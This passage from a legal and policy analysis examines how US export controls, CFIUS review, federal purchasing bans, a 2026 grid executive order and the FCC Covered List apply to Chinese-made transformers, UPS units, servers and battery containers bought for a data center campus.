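As worded, the order's main prohibition does not cover a battery container that a US company assembles from Chinese cells. The cells and firmware easily establish a link to China, but that link matters only if the equipment is foreign-produced. The prohibition could therefore apply to a Korean-made UPS because of its Chinese cells, but not to the US-assembled container, even if its firmware is also Chinese. The 2020 order was not limited to foreign-produced equipment. The exemption could cover much of the market, since US factories can assemble more than three times as much storage as they can make cells for.

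Stoel Rives advises companies not to build a sourcing strategy on this reading, which could fail in several ways. The Energy Department could decide that bolting ready-made Chinese modules into a steel box is not assembly. The order also prohibits transactions that evade it, and this might apply to a supplier that moved only the last step of production to Texas. A US company that was already assembling containers before August 2026 would have a better defense.

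Stoel Rives warns that the imported cells might also be banned in their own right, because the order directly mentions critical components. The text supports arguments on both sides. An importer could argue that the order's equipment list names battery storage systems, not cells, and that unlisted items are out of scope. The department could respond that the order lets agencies consider "other supply chain dependencies" when deciding what is in scope.

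The order gives the Energy Secretary clearer authority over some equipment already in place than over identical equipment that arrives later. It lets the Secretary set conditions on "foreign manufactured or operated" equipment that an owner acquired or installed before 26 August 2026. The order does not define that phrase, but a container whose Chinese supplier can log in and change settings might well count as foreign operated. If an identical container arrived a month after that date, this provision would not apply, and the ban would not cover it either because it would treat the container as American. A separate clause on replacing dangerous equipment might fill the gap.

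The Department of Energy has asked for public comments on definitions, foreign ownership and how to trace supply chains, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). Its rules are due around 24 December. Canary Media's *Trump emergency order casts uncertainty over grid battery growth* reports that, until then, the order's vague wording could leave the legal status of gigawatts of battery projects uncertain.

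### Chinese-owned factories outside China

Suppose a private Chinese company owns a transformer plant in Mexico. If the plant does substantial work, customs treats its output as Mexican. The FCC's formula would treat that output like any other Mexican factory's. But under the executive order, the parent is a Covered Foreign Entity because it is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, and the plant is covered because the parent owns it. Moving production from China to Mexico would therefore change the tariff on the company's transformers but leave them equally exposed to a ban.

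Moving it to Texas would change much more, because equipment that a Chinese-owned plant assembles in the United States is not foreign-produced. The order's main prohibition would not apply, even if engineers in China wrote the firmware and kept remote access. The FCC's formula has a similar gap. A Chinese-owned US inverter factory would probably lose the tax credit, but its products could still qualify as domestic end products if enough of their components were American, because that condition does not depend on ownership.

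These results would make sense if the government cared only about losing supply, because a plant in Texas can keep running when China stops exports, at least until it runs out of Chinese parts. They make little sense as protection against sabotage, because an owner can send a harmful update from anywhere.

### Whether origin predicts control

A test of origin can guard against sabotage only if where a device was made indicates who can give it commands. The two are somewhat connected, because a company that builds an inverter usually writes its firmware and often runs the online platform that manages it. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to be able to control an inverter made in China than one made in Ohio.

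A label is more likely to mislead buyers about where a product comes from and who controls it when different companies make the parts, write the software and sell the product. Sol-Ark sold inverters under a US brand but said it had no control over what Deye, the Chinese maker of their hardware and software, did to them in 2024. The Chinese transformer that federal officials diverted to Sandia had mostly US-made digital controls.

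Control of equipment can also change after it is sold, because the manufacturer may get a new owner or hand maintenance to a contractor in another country. Neither change affects the equipment's customs origin. Ownership tests can reflect a change of owner, but "control" in these laws generally means control of a company rather than of a device. For example, the firm that assembles the battery container is fully American and controls its own business, but not the firmware.

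Of the four test items, the transformer and the battery container show the largest errors. A country test would block the transformer, which gives China little access, and the order's assembly rule would allow the container, which gives China the most. These are only four cases, chosen to be difficult. For most equipment with Chinese firmware, a test based on country and one based on access would give the same result.

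### Country or function

Supporters of a country test start with Chinese law. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Since 2021, makers of network products have also had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, which can give the Chinese government early knowledge of weaknesses in equipment abroad. A Chinese company that has no wish to harm its customers may still be unable to refuse an order, and a technical inspection cannot measure that risk.

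This argument strongly supports looking at jurisdiction but gives little reason to look at the place of assembly. The intelligence law binds companies and people, so a Chinese company remains bound by it when it opens a factory in Mexico. A German company's plant in China is also exposed, though its firmware may come from Munich. The argument cannot justify treating German or Korean inverters as foreign, as the FCC's rule does, although Morrison Foerster describes Chinese technology as the rule's widely understood target.

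A country test is also simpler than a test of what a device can do. Importers already have to declare where goods come from, and officials can check the declarations against factory records. Testing a device's capabilities takes laboratories and time. When the national laboratories searched for hidden radios, they inspected about 30 inverters, a tiny sample of the models and firmware versions in use.

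But origin is harder to determine when a product has parts and software from several countries. Manufacturers want clearer rules for software and digital products whose country of origin is hard to determine, Walton reported in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (2026). In 2020, according to POWER Magazine, grid operators told the Energy Department that most bulk-power equipment contained some Chinese-made components, and asked for an assessment of the risk. Owners' records may not show where installed equipment came from, and in September 2026 the department asked how to estimate its origin in such cases, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026).

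The alternative is to regulate equipment by what it can do and who can access it. In *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, Trabish (2026) reported in November that industry groups supported the order's aim of securing the grid but objected that restrictions by geography, rather than by function and capability, miss the point and threaten investment. A function test would let an operator buy a Chinese transformer that has no Chinese electronics, during a shortage in which the wait for another can last years. It would also cover the battery container, wherever it was assembled.

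The companies making this argument have a commercial interest in cheap and plentiful equipment. That does not make them wrong, but their proposal has weaknesses. A supplier can change what a device does by updating it after an inspection. It can also sell a device without its communications module and ship the module later. The FCC has tried to prevent this by covering inverters that are "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" such a module, and Steptoe warns that packaging the module separately may not take an inverter outside the rule. Regulators can write function tests that are hard to evade, but enforcing them will require more technical staff than enforcing a country test.

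The FCC's inverter rule already combines the two approaches by pairing a function, remote communication, with a place of production. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) contrasts the federal order with Texas's Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021, which centers on remote access. The Texas law bars businesses from agreements that would give companies with Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean owners or headquarters access to critical infrastructure, including the electric grid. It makes an exception for access that the business allows for warranty and support, and a battery supplier would normally describe its firmware updates that way.

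When assessing the risk of sabotage, it is better to ask first which company can send a device commands or updates, and then which government can compel that company. For the risk of a supply cutoff, a test based on country is the right one because the factory's location matters directly.

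## What export controls, investment review and federal purchasing rules leave out

A private US company that orders a Chinese transformer for its own site normally needs no approval under US export controls, foreign-investment review or federal purchasing rules, because it is not exporting goods, taking foreign investment or selling to the government. All three can still affect a data center in less obvious ways. China's export controls can also stop the shipment, even when no US law does.

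### What the Export Administration Regulations cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a single foreign country. They also cover the release of technology to foreign nationals. If a company in Texas shows controlled designs or source code to a Chinese engineer, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

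The EAR apply to every item in the United States, to US-made items anywhere, and to some foreign goods that contain enough US parts or depend on US technology. Many of these items need no license. For example, most transformers, breakers and batteries fall into a residual category called EAR99, which companies can ship freely to most customers. Advanced AI processors need a license for China and a number of other countries.

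None of these rules restricts importing a transformer from Ningbo, China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no jurisdiction over imports, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). But ordering a transformer can involve an export, because the buyer may send technical drawings to the manufacturer. Ordinary substation drawings would rarely need a license unless the manufacturer is on the Entity List.

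### Buying from a company on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government believes have acted, or might act, against US security or foreign policy interests. A company needs a license to supply them with the items specified in their listing, often everything subject to the EAR. BIS usually presumes that it will refuse the license.

Huawei, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed in 2019, makes uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) and inverters as well as telecommunications equipment. A US chipmaker needs a license to sell Huawei a processor, but the Export Administration Regulations do not stop a US data center from buying a Huawei UPS. BIS confirms that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company, though it considers any dealing with such a company a red flag and advises caution. Other rules, such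 as the FCC's, may still block a particular product.

If the UPS contains US chips, the buyer should also check that Huawei obtained them lawfully, because knowingly dealing in illegally exported goods is a violation. Returning a faulty circuit board to Huawei for repair would be an export to a listed company, and emailing Huawei a technical drawing might be one too. During a service visit, giving Huawei's staff controlled technology or source code may require a license, although BIS allows companies to sell goods to a listed firm's staff while they are in the United States.

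The Treasury Department's separate list of Specially Designated Nationals is much stricter. US companies generally may not deal with anyone on it, whether buying or selling.

An Entity List designation can also end purchases indirectly, by cutting off the parts a supplier needs. Chinese transceiver makers are vulnerable because they rely on American signal processors. If BIS listed InnoLight, for example, US customers could still legally buy its modules, but InnoLight might be unable to make them. A listing might not keep Chinese transceivers out, however, since InnoLight could find other processors. It would have even less effect on a transformer maker, whose main materials are steel, copper and oil.

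A listing does not automatically extend to separately incorporated subsidiaries. In 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would apply license requirements to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. BIS then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The EAR allow a US company to buy from such an affiliate whether or not the rule is in effect.

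### How export controls still affect a US campus

#### Servers assembled abroad

The processors in the test servers are US-designed, but a factory in Taiwan probably made them. They are still subject to the EAR, which covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Sending them from Taiwan to the assembly plant in Mexico is therefore a re-export, but bringing the finished servers into Texas is not.

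The Mexican plant's location should not trigger a license requirement, but its ownership can. The EAR require a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the factory is. A Chinese-owned plant in Mexico would therefore need a license to receive processors that its Taiwanese competitor can receive without one.

In November 2026, a BIS rule complicated server assembly in Southeast Asia by adding license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the US if the exporter files reports. The rule also keeps an existing license exception for manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).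 These exemptions should let most server production for US operators continue, although a paperwork problem at a Malaysian factory could still delay a data center in Texas.

#### Faulty and used equipment

Once foreign equipment arrives in the United States, sending it back out is an export, even if it is returning to its maker. An operator can usually return a failed Chinese transceiver under warranty without a license if the maker is not on the Entity List. But an operator that sells its old servers to a broker in Hong Kong needs a license for the AI processors inside them, and so does a broker who buys the servers in Texas and ships them to Hong Kong. Investigators use trade data to try to detect chips smuggled out without a license.

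#### Remote access through data centers abroad

The same November rule restricts foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import advanced Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. One such provider, Singapore-based Megaspeed, was suspected of also diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

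BIS issued the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among them.

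The rule also applies when a foreign data center takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Data centers that already had such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that select what users see on shopping sites and social media.

A data center in the United States is mostly outside this rule, because delivering chips from one US site to another is not an export. A US campus could apparently still rent thousands of processors to a Chinese company. However, the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the new control as covering data centers "wherever located." Read literally, that phrase could require a license to send chips to the Mexican assembly plant if the exporter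 knew that the Texas campus would serve a large Chinese customer. The rule's summary refers only to overseas data centers, so the bureau probably did not intend this result.

Where a campus's transformers or batteries were made makes no difference under the rule. However, the rule includes a warning that the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions, among other penalties, against countries that tolerate evasion. The department would have to impose those restrictions under a power other than the EAR, but they could reduce the supply of foreign-assembled servers to US sites.

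### China's controls on shipments to the United States

China's Export Control Law allows Beijing to require a license before a Chinese transformer leaves port and to refuse to grant one, a power the EAR do not give Washington over that transformer. So far Beijing has used this power mainly on materials and technology rather than finished power equipment, and it has paused many of the controls that affect the United States.

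China's pauses on its export controls are short. Its 2024 ban on shipping gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, as are stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate pause covers controls announced in October 2025, including those on lithium batteries, synthetic graphite for battery anodes and rare-earth materials, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that this pause now runs until 10 January 2027. Both pauses had been due to end in November, but China extended each by two months while it negotiated a longer trade deal with the United States.

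Other controls remain in force. In late 2025 Pillsbury noted that China had left in place its April 2025 licensing requirement for medium and heavy rare earths, some of which go into the magnets of fan and pump motors. China also still bans exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A data center that does computing for the Pentagon might count as a military user, in which case a defense contract could prevent it from buying some Chinese parts.

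These measures do not cover finished transformers, servers or transceivers. Even if China ended the pause, the battery controls would probably not stop the cells in the test container, because the October 2025 notice applies to cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram and LFP cells usually store less than 200. The notice also covers high-grade LFP cathode material, graphite anodes and battery-making machinery, so ending the pause could harm US factories trying to make cells more than US buyers of Chinese cells. Antimony is a more immediate concern for operators that use lead-acid UPS batteries. The pause lifts the ban on exports to US customers, but exporters still need a Chinese license for each shipment.

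China has also copied the US practice of applying export controls to companies abroad. Its October 2025 measures would restrict foreign companies that export rare-earth materials of Chinese origin, so a Korean or Mexican factory might need Beijing's permission to ship a product to Texas. The current pause covers these provisions, according to *China*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures.

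On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict a Chinese company installing a controlled model in a US data center, but not US users who reach the model through a website or programming interface. Technology already public is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal covers know-how and software, so it adds little to the risk of losing power equipment.

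### When CFIUS can review a supplier

CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, can examine deals that give a foreign person control of a US business, some smaller investments in sensitive businesses, and some purchases and leases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites. An equipment purchase normally falls outside its review because the supplier acquires no part of the buyer's business or land. Even a maintenance contract with permanent remote access does not normally qualify, because the committee's rules define control as the power to decide important matters for a company, such as selling its assets or appointing its managers.

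A foreign supplier would come under review if it took a stake large enough to give it control of the US business. The rules set no minimum percentage. A smaller stake counts only if the business deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and if the investor gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a role in certain decisions. The rules list data centers as critical infrastructure when they share a site with the landing point of an undersea cable, so a campus in inland Texas would not meet that test. It might still be covered because of its high-voltage equipment or its customers' personal data.

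Supplier credit is another possible route. A battery maker that lets the operator pay over ten years has made a loan, which CFIUS would not usually review. CFIUS could review the loan if it gave the lender rights like a shareholder's, or if the operator defaulted and the lender was about to take over the site.

In two cases the government used its power over investments to force the removal of equipment. Ralls, a US company owned by two executives of the Chinese machinery maker Sany, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon and planned to install Sany turbines. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects and barred it from selling Sany equipment for use there. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency company with Chinese owners, to sell its land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and remove its computing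 equipment. He cited the risk that foreign-made equipment on the site could help with spying. In both cases the government had jurisdiction because of who had bought the property. If an American-owned company had owned the Wyoming site and bought identical machines for it, CFIUS could not have reviewed that purchase.

CFIUS can also influence purchases by setting conditions on an investor who has no connection to the supplier. When Japan's SoftBank bought the US phone company Sprint in 2013, it agreed to let US officials review Sprint's choice of some network suppliers. The deal also provided for the removal of Huawei equipment from Clearwire, a wireless company that Sprint was acquiring. If a foreign fund invested in the Texas campus, the committee could ask for a say in the choice of the campus's batteries or network equipment. It cannot do this while the campus is entirely American-owned.

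### Federal purchasing bans

Federal purchasing rules name particular suppliers, and their effects on contractors vary widely. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act affects contractors most broadly. It covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when it serves certain security purposes. The law has barred agencies from buying this equipment since August 2019 and, since August 2020, from signing contracts with companies that use it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government.

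A cloud company with a federal contract could therefore be in violation if it uses a Huawei network switch in a hall that serves only private customers, or Hikvision cameras to guard the site. The ban on use applies to the company that signs the contract, not to its parent or sister companies, so a corporate group can limit its exposure by selling to the government through a separate subsidiary. The law also exempts equipment that cannot route user data or make its contents visible.

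Section 889 has little effect on the equipment examined here. It does not name Sanxing, InnoLight or the large Chinese battery makers. A Huawei UPS would probably also fall outside it, since a UPS is not telecommunications equipment and does not handle user data.

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which makes processors and controllers for other firms, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. These chips can be hard to detect inside other products. An American-brand server might have a YMTC memory chip in a storage drive, and a battery management system might have a controller that SMIC made for another company.

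Unlike Section 889, Section 5949 does not bar a contractor from using the banned products elsewhere in its business. An agency that buys servers will have to make sure they comply. A cloud company's obligations are less clear when an agency rents computing time, because the law covers electronic "services" but the company keeps the server. A transformer's temperature monitor is even further removed from what the agency is buying. The law also does not require anyone to remove chips already in equipment when the ban takes effect.

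The government can ban other suppliers without a new act of Congress. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the heads of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community can order agencies to exclude a supplier or remove its products. The law covers computers and devices with embedded information technology, so an order could cover a battery container or the monitors on a transformer. A contractor may not supply the banned product or use it to perform the contract, but may still use it in unrelated work. The first public order, in 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software.

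Congress has also restricted batteries, but only for the military. From October 2027, the Defense Department may not buy batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD. The ban would probably not apply to the battery storage containers at a private campus that rents computing power to the Pentagon, because the campus is not selling it batteries.

### The four purchases

The table assumes that no supplier is on the Entity List. It leaves out CFIUS because the committee's role does not depend on the item bought. CFIUS has a role only if a foreign supplier or other investor gains a qualifying interest in the campus, or land near a sensitive site. The last column applies only if the operator sells to the federal government.

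| Item | US export controls | China's mineral and battery controls | Federal purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | None on the import; technical drawings sent to China are exports | Finished unit not covered | An exclusion order could cover its electronics |
| UPS | None on the import; parts returned abroad are exports | Typical cells fall below the paused threshold | Section 889 does not name the cell maker; an exclusion order could cover the unit |
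| Servers | Apply to processors sent to Mexico and to servers later sold abroad | Transceivers not covered, though some of their materials are | Section 5949 could bar an agency from buying servers with listed chips |
| Battery container | None on imported cells or incoming firmware | Typical LFP cells fall below the paused threshold | An exclusion order could cover its management system |

A federal contract would change the rules most for the servers. If an agency bought them for its own use after December 2027, their Chinese transceivers would be acceptable unless they contained chips from the companies named in Section 5949. The American signal processors in InnoLight's modules would be acceptable, but the agency would need to know who made the small controller chip in each module.

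The three regimes largely do not cover the battery container, even though its Chinese supplier can change how it works by updating its firmware. Export controls do not apply to firmware that arrives from China, and investment review does not apply to the right to update it, because that right is not an investment. Sending the US assembler's own source code to China so that the supplier could adapt the firmware would be an export, but it would probably not need a license. An exclusion order could keep the container out of federal work, but the supplier could still update identical containers at private campuses.

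## The FCC Covered List, power inverters and optical transceivers

The FCC can block equipment that export controls and investment review do not cover, because most new electronic devices need its authorization to be sold in the United States. Congress created this power to prevent radio interference, since nearly all digital electronics give off some radio energy. Before 1968 the FCC could act only against people who used an interfering device. Congress then extended its authority to makers, importers and sellers, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The FCC must by law regulate in the public interest, and courts have accepted that this includes national security.

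### From a security finding to a sales ban

A product goes through four steps before the FCC blocks it:

1. A body that Congress has authorized, such as a national security agency or a group of agencies that the White House convenes, determines that the product poses an unacceptable risk to national security.
2. The FCC adds the product to its Covered List. It must do so, and it cannot list anything on its own initiative.
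3. Companies that apply for authorization of a new device certify that the list does not cover it.
4. Covered devices get no authorization, so nobody may legally market them or import them for sale.

Congress created the list in 2020, at first to keep risky equipment out of networks that receive federal subsidies. A 2021 law also directed the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, and the FCC adopted that ban in 2022.

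The FCC authorizes equipment by model, so a Chinese factory can keep sending inverters to the United States if the FCC approved the model before the listing. Morrison Foerster points out that any new model or variant needs its own authorization.

Makers can normally modify an approved device without a new authorization. Small changes need no filing, and larger ones need new test results. In December 2025 the FCC stopped allowing such changes for covered equipment, so listing a product would also have blocked security patches for models already in use. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) restored permission for software and firmware updates to approved inverters until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware, so an inverter maker that has to replace a discontinued chip may need a new authorization, which it cannot get.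 Makers and sellers of consumer routers faced this problem earlier in 2026, and the FCC gave some of them one-year waivers for limited hardware changes.

The FCC can also restrict models it has already approved. In October 2025 it set up a procedure for stopping further imports of a covered model without revoking its authorization. It has since proposed such a ban for "military-grade" foreign drones, according to Pillsbury, and could later do the same for inverters.

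### Conditional approval

A foreign maker of a new inverter can ask the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which exempts the product from the list. Lawyers at Covington & Burling write on LexBlog (2026) that applicants must disclose their ownership, manufacturing and supply chain, and submit a "detailed, time-bound plan" to start or expand production in the United States. Applications are due by 1 January 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

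Lawyers disagree about how long an approval lasts. projectfinance.law's *Updated Foreign Inverter Ban* describes any approval as temporary, while Conventus Law describes inverter approvals, unlike router approvals, as indefinite. A data center operator planning to buy the same inverter over five years of construction would need to know which is right.

### From named companies to whole categories

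For its first four years the list named particular companies, nearly all of them Chinese. Since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them. The main additions are:

| Date | Addition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2021 | Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua | Company |
| March to September 2022 | Kaspersky security products and the services of several Chinese phone companies | Company |
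| 22 December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Place of production |
| 23 March 2026 | Consumer routers | Place of production |
| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters and mobile robots, including humanoids | Place of production |

The router entry does not affect the switches and routers in an AI cluster, because it covers only consumer-grade devices meant mainly for homes.

Officials have tended to list a category broadly and then narrow it. They exempted some drones within about two weeks of listing them, and later exempted toy drones. They revised the inverter entry after 23 days.

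### The inverter listing

On 27 July 2026 a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its determination on inverters. The group found two unacceptable risks: a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the US economy, and a cybersecurity weakness that threatened critical infrastructure. The FCC (2026) added foreign-produced inverters to the Covered List the next day, with no grace period.

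The original entry covered inverters that could communicate by Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth or a "similar connection." On 20 August the FCC replaced it with a definition that has two parts, both of which must apply:

- The inverter is designed to run in parallel with an electric utility, supplying the same loads and sometimes sending power to the grid.
- It contains, or can accept, a part that allows remote communication, control or monitoring, whether wired or wireless.

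The revision added wired connections but dropped inverters that cannot connect to the grid. The Department of War reasoned that a failure in those inverters would have only local effects, which their owners could generally manage. The revision also added the tax credit exemption to the test of foreign production.

The listing does not require anyone to remove installed inverters. Martin adds that it does not affect sales to federal agencies or devices already purchased. Companies may also import small batches of unauthorized inverters for development and testing.

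China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026).

### Chinese components inside other products

Until 2026, a company could usually avoid the ban on Huawei equipment by putting a Huawei chip in its own product. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr proposed closing this gap on 1 July 2026, and the commission adopted the rule on 22 July. The rule took effect on 13 October, according to Pillsbury. It does not affect devices authorized earlier or applications that were already pending.

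The FCC now refuses to authorize a device that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a company named on the list if it would have refused the whole device had that company made it. Roughly, a component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second. The FCC says, for example, that a battery management system is logic-bearing but a plain battery cell is not. Industry groups had called the term too vague, so the FCC based its definition on one it already used for digital devices.

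The rule's direct effect on data centers is small, because the August 2026 list does not name the large Chinese makers of batteries and optical transceivers. The rule also does not apply to components from companies whose products are covered only because of where they are made. The FCC considered a much wider ban on components from any company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. It declined for lack of evidence in the record but reserved the right to revisit the idea. It also left out software and firmware, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce.

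The analyst Chris McGuire asked the FCC to list the Chinese chipmakers that Section 5949 will exclude from federal purchases. The FCC replied that it could not do this itself. But if an authorized agency made a single new determination about those companies' communications equipment, the FCC would stop authorizing devices that contained their chips. The restriction would then cover new models sold to anyone, not just federal agencies.

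### The draft ban on optical transceivers

On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on importing new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Stanciuc describes the plan as a narrower version of an earlier draft that covered many kinds of Chinese data center equipment.

Investors reacted the next day. Shares in InnoLight fell by as much as 14 or 16 percent during trading (news outlets differ), and shares in its rival Eoptolink also fell. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) reports that the suppliers tried to calm their investors.

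Both the share prices and the criticism of the plan reflected how much of the world's transceiver supply comes from China. Counterpoint estimates that China accounted for about two-thirds of the transceivers shipped in 2025, and puts its share of revenue from those used for data communications at about 60 percent. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, gives a market share of 56 percent. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Counterpoint warned that a ban would raise costs for Amazon, Microsoft and other US cloud companies.

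Reuters described the plan as an unpublished draft, although Martindale's headline calls it a proposal. The FCC also could not have completed the ban alone, because it needs a determination from a security body before it can add anything to the Covered List.

The industry's fears eased in mid-September. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the FCC had completed new equipment rules that did not include transceivers. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported the same outcome a day later.

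These reports probably refer to the component rule adopted in July. That rule was to take effect 30 days after its official publication, so a start date of 13 October implies that it was published shortly before the reports appeared. If so, the news was less reassuring than it sounded, because the rule applies to companies already on the list, and InnoLight was never on it. The rule's publication did not show whether officials had abandoned the separate draft on transceivers.

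No public decision on that draft appears to have been made since September. Transceivers are not on the August version of the list, and no determination about them seems to be public. The idea still has supporters. In comments on the component rule, McGuire and two Hudson Institute scholars, David Feith and Michael Sobolik, named optical transceivers among the parts an adversary could exploit.

A ban on new models would take effect gradually. Operators could keep buying approved 800-gigabit modules, but AI clusters are already moving to modules twice as fast, so Chinese suppliers would lose more of the US market with each new generation.

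### Which data center equipment needs authorization

The FCC authorizes equipment in two main ways. Devices that transmit radio signals on purpose, such as a Wi-Fi module, generally need certification, which involves a laboratory test, an application to an approved certification body and a public FCC ID number. Most other digital equipment, normally including servers and data center switches, needs only a supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier has the device tested, keeps the records and files nothing with the FCC unless asked. Purely passive items such as copper coils, steel cores and bare battery cells need no authorization.

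Covered equipment cannot be authorized through either certification or a supplier's own declaration of conformity. But when a supplier makes its own declaration, no outside body checks beforehand whether the list covers the product. An importer could misread or ignore the definition of an inverter, and the FCC might not learn of the sale. The commission has proposed requiring certification for products in the listed categories, registration of self-declared devices, and lists of the hardware and software inside certified devices. The comment period ended on 21 September.

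#### The large transformer

The FCC has no authority over the transformer's core and coils. The transformer's monitors and tap-changer controller are digital devices, but FCC rules exempt equipment used only as a control or power system by a public utility or in an industrial plant. It is unclear whether a private data center's substation qualifies for this exemption. Either way, the Covered List does not include the monitors or controller, because they are neither inverters nor products of a named company, so the transformer can enter the country.

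#### The UPS

If the UPS had a wireless connection, the July entry would probably have covered it, because it contains an inverter and is made abroad. The August revision probably excludes it. Steptoe reads the new definition as excluding equipment not meant to run in parallel with a utility, and an ordinary UPS supplies the servers behind it and does not send power to the grid.

Some newer UPS models can return battery power to the grid when a utility needs it. The Covered List would probably cover a foreign-made model with that feature and a network connection.

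#### The servers

A supplier can declare the Mexican-assembled servers compliant because the Covered List includes neither servers nor the makers of their Chinese transceivers. If Huawei had made the transceivers, the component rule might block a new server model.

Transceivers are a harder case because FCC rules generally exempt parts that work only inside another device's enclosure, but operators often buy transceivers separately and plug them in from outside. To ban them by refusing authorization, the FCC would have to decide which modules need authorization.

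A transceiver listing would also need to address modules that arrive inside servers. If officials listed foreign-made transceivers as a category, the component rule would not automatically apply, because it covers only named companies. An operator might be unable to import a new Chinese module separately but still be able to import it inside a server from Mexico. Officials could prevent this by also listing products that contain the modules. They did something similar with drones by including critical components.

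#### The battery container

Whether the list affects the battery container depends on the inverter that connects it to the site's electricity. This inverter normally runs in parallel with the grid and accepts remote commands, so the list covers new models unless they count as American. The container may hold only cells and a management system, with the inverter in a separate cabinet. An operator could then comply with the listing by pairing a US-made inverter with Chinese cells and Chinese firmware.

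The management system could still disconnect the cells on the Chinese supplier's command. The system is a logic-bearing component, but the supplier is not on the Covered List, and the component rule does not cover firmware. The inverter listing therefore regulates only one of the ways the container could be sabotaged remotely.

### Security or industrial policy

Critics argue that the category listings are a way to bring factories to the United States. Stoel Rives' *It Happened* notes that the exemption for inverters depends on a commitment to US manufacturing rather than on security. A German company with well-protected firmware could fail to qualify because it had no plan to build in the United States. The Covington lawyers do not condemn the policy, but they also see the listings as part of the administration's growing tendency to treat economic security and industrial policy as core national-security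 priorities.

The treatment of approved models supports the critics. If Chinese inverters are dangerous because their makers can shut them down remotely, older models are as dangerous as new ones, yet imports of approved models continue. A sudden cutoff would have left buyers without equipment, which may explain why these imports are still allowed. But a policy aimed mainly at preventing sabotage would probably have singled out Chinese suppliers and set an end date for imports of their existing models.

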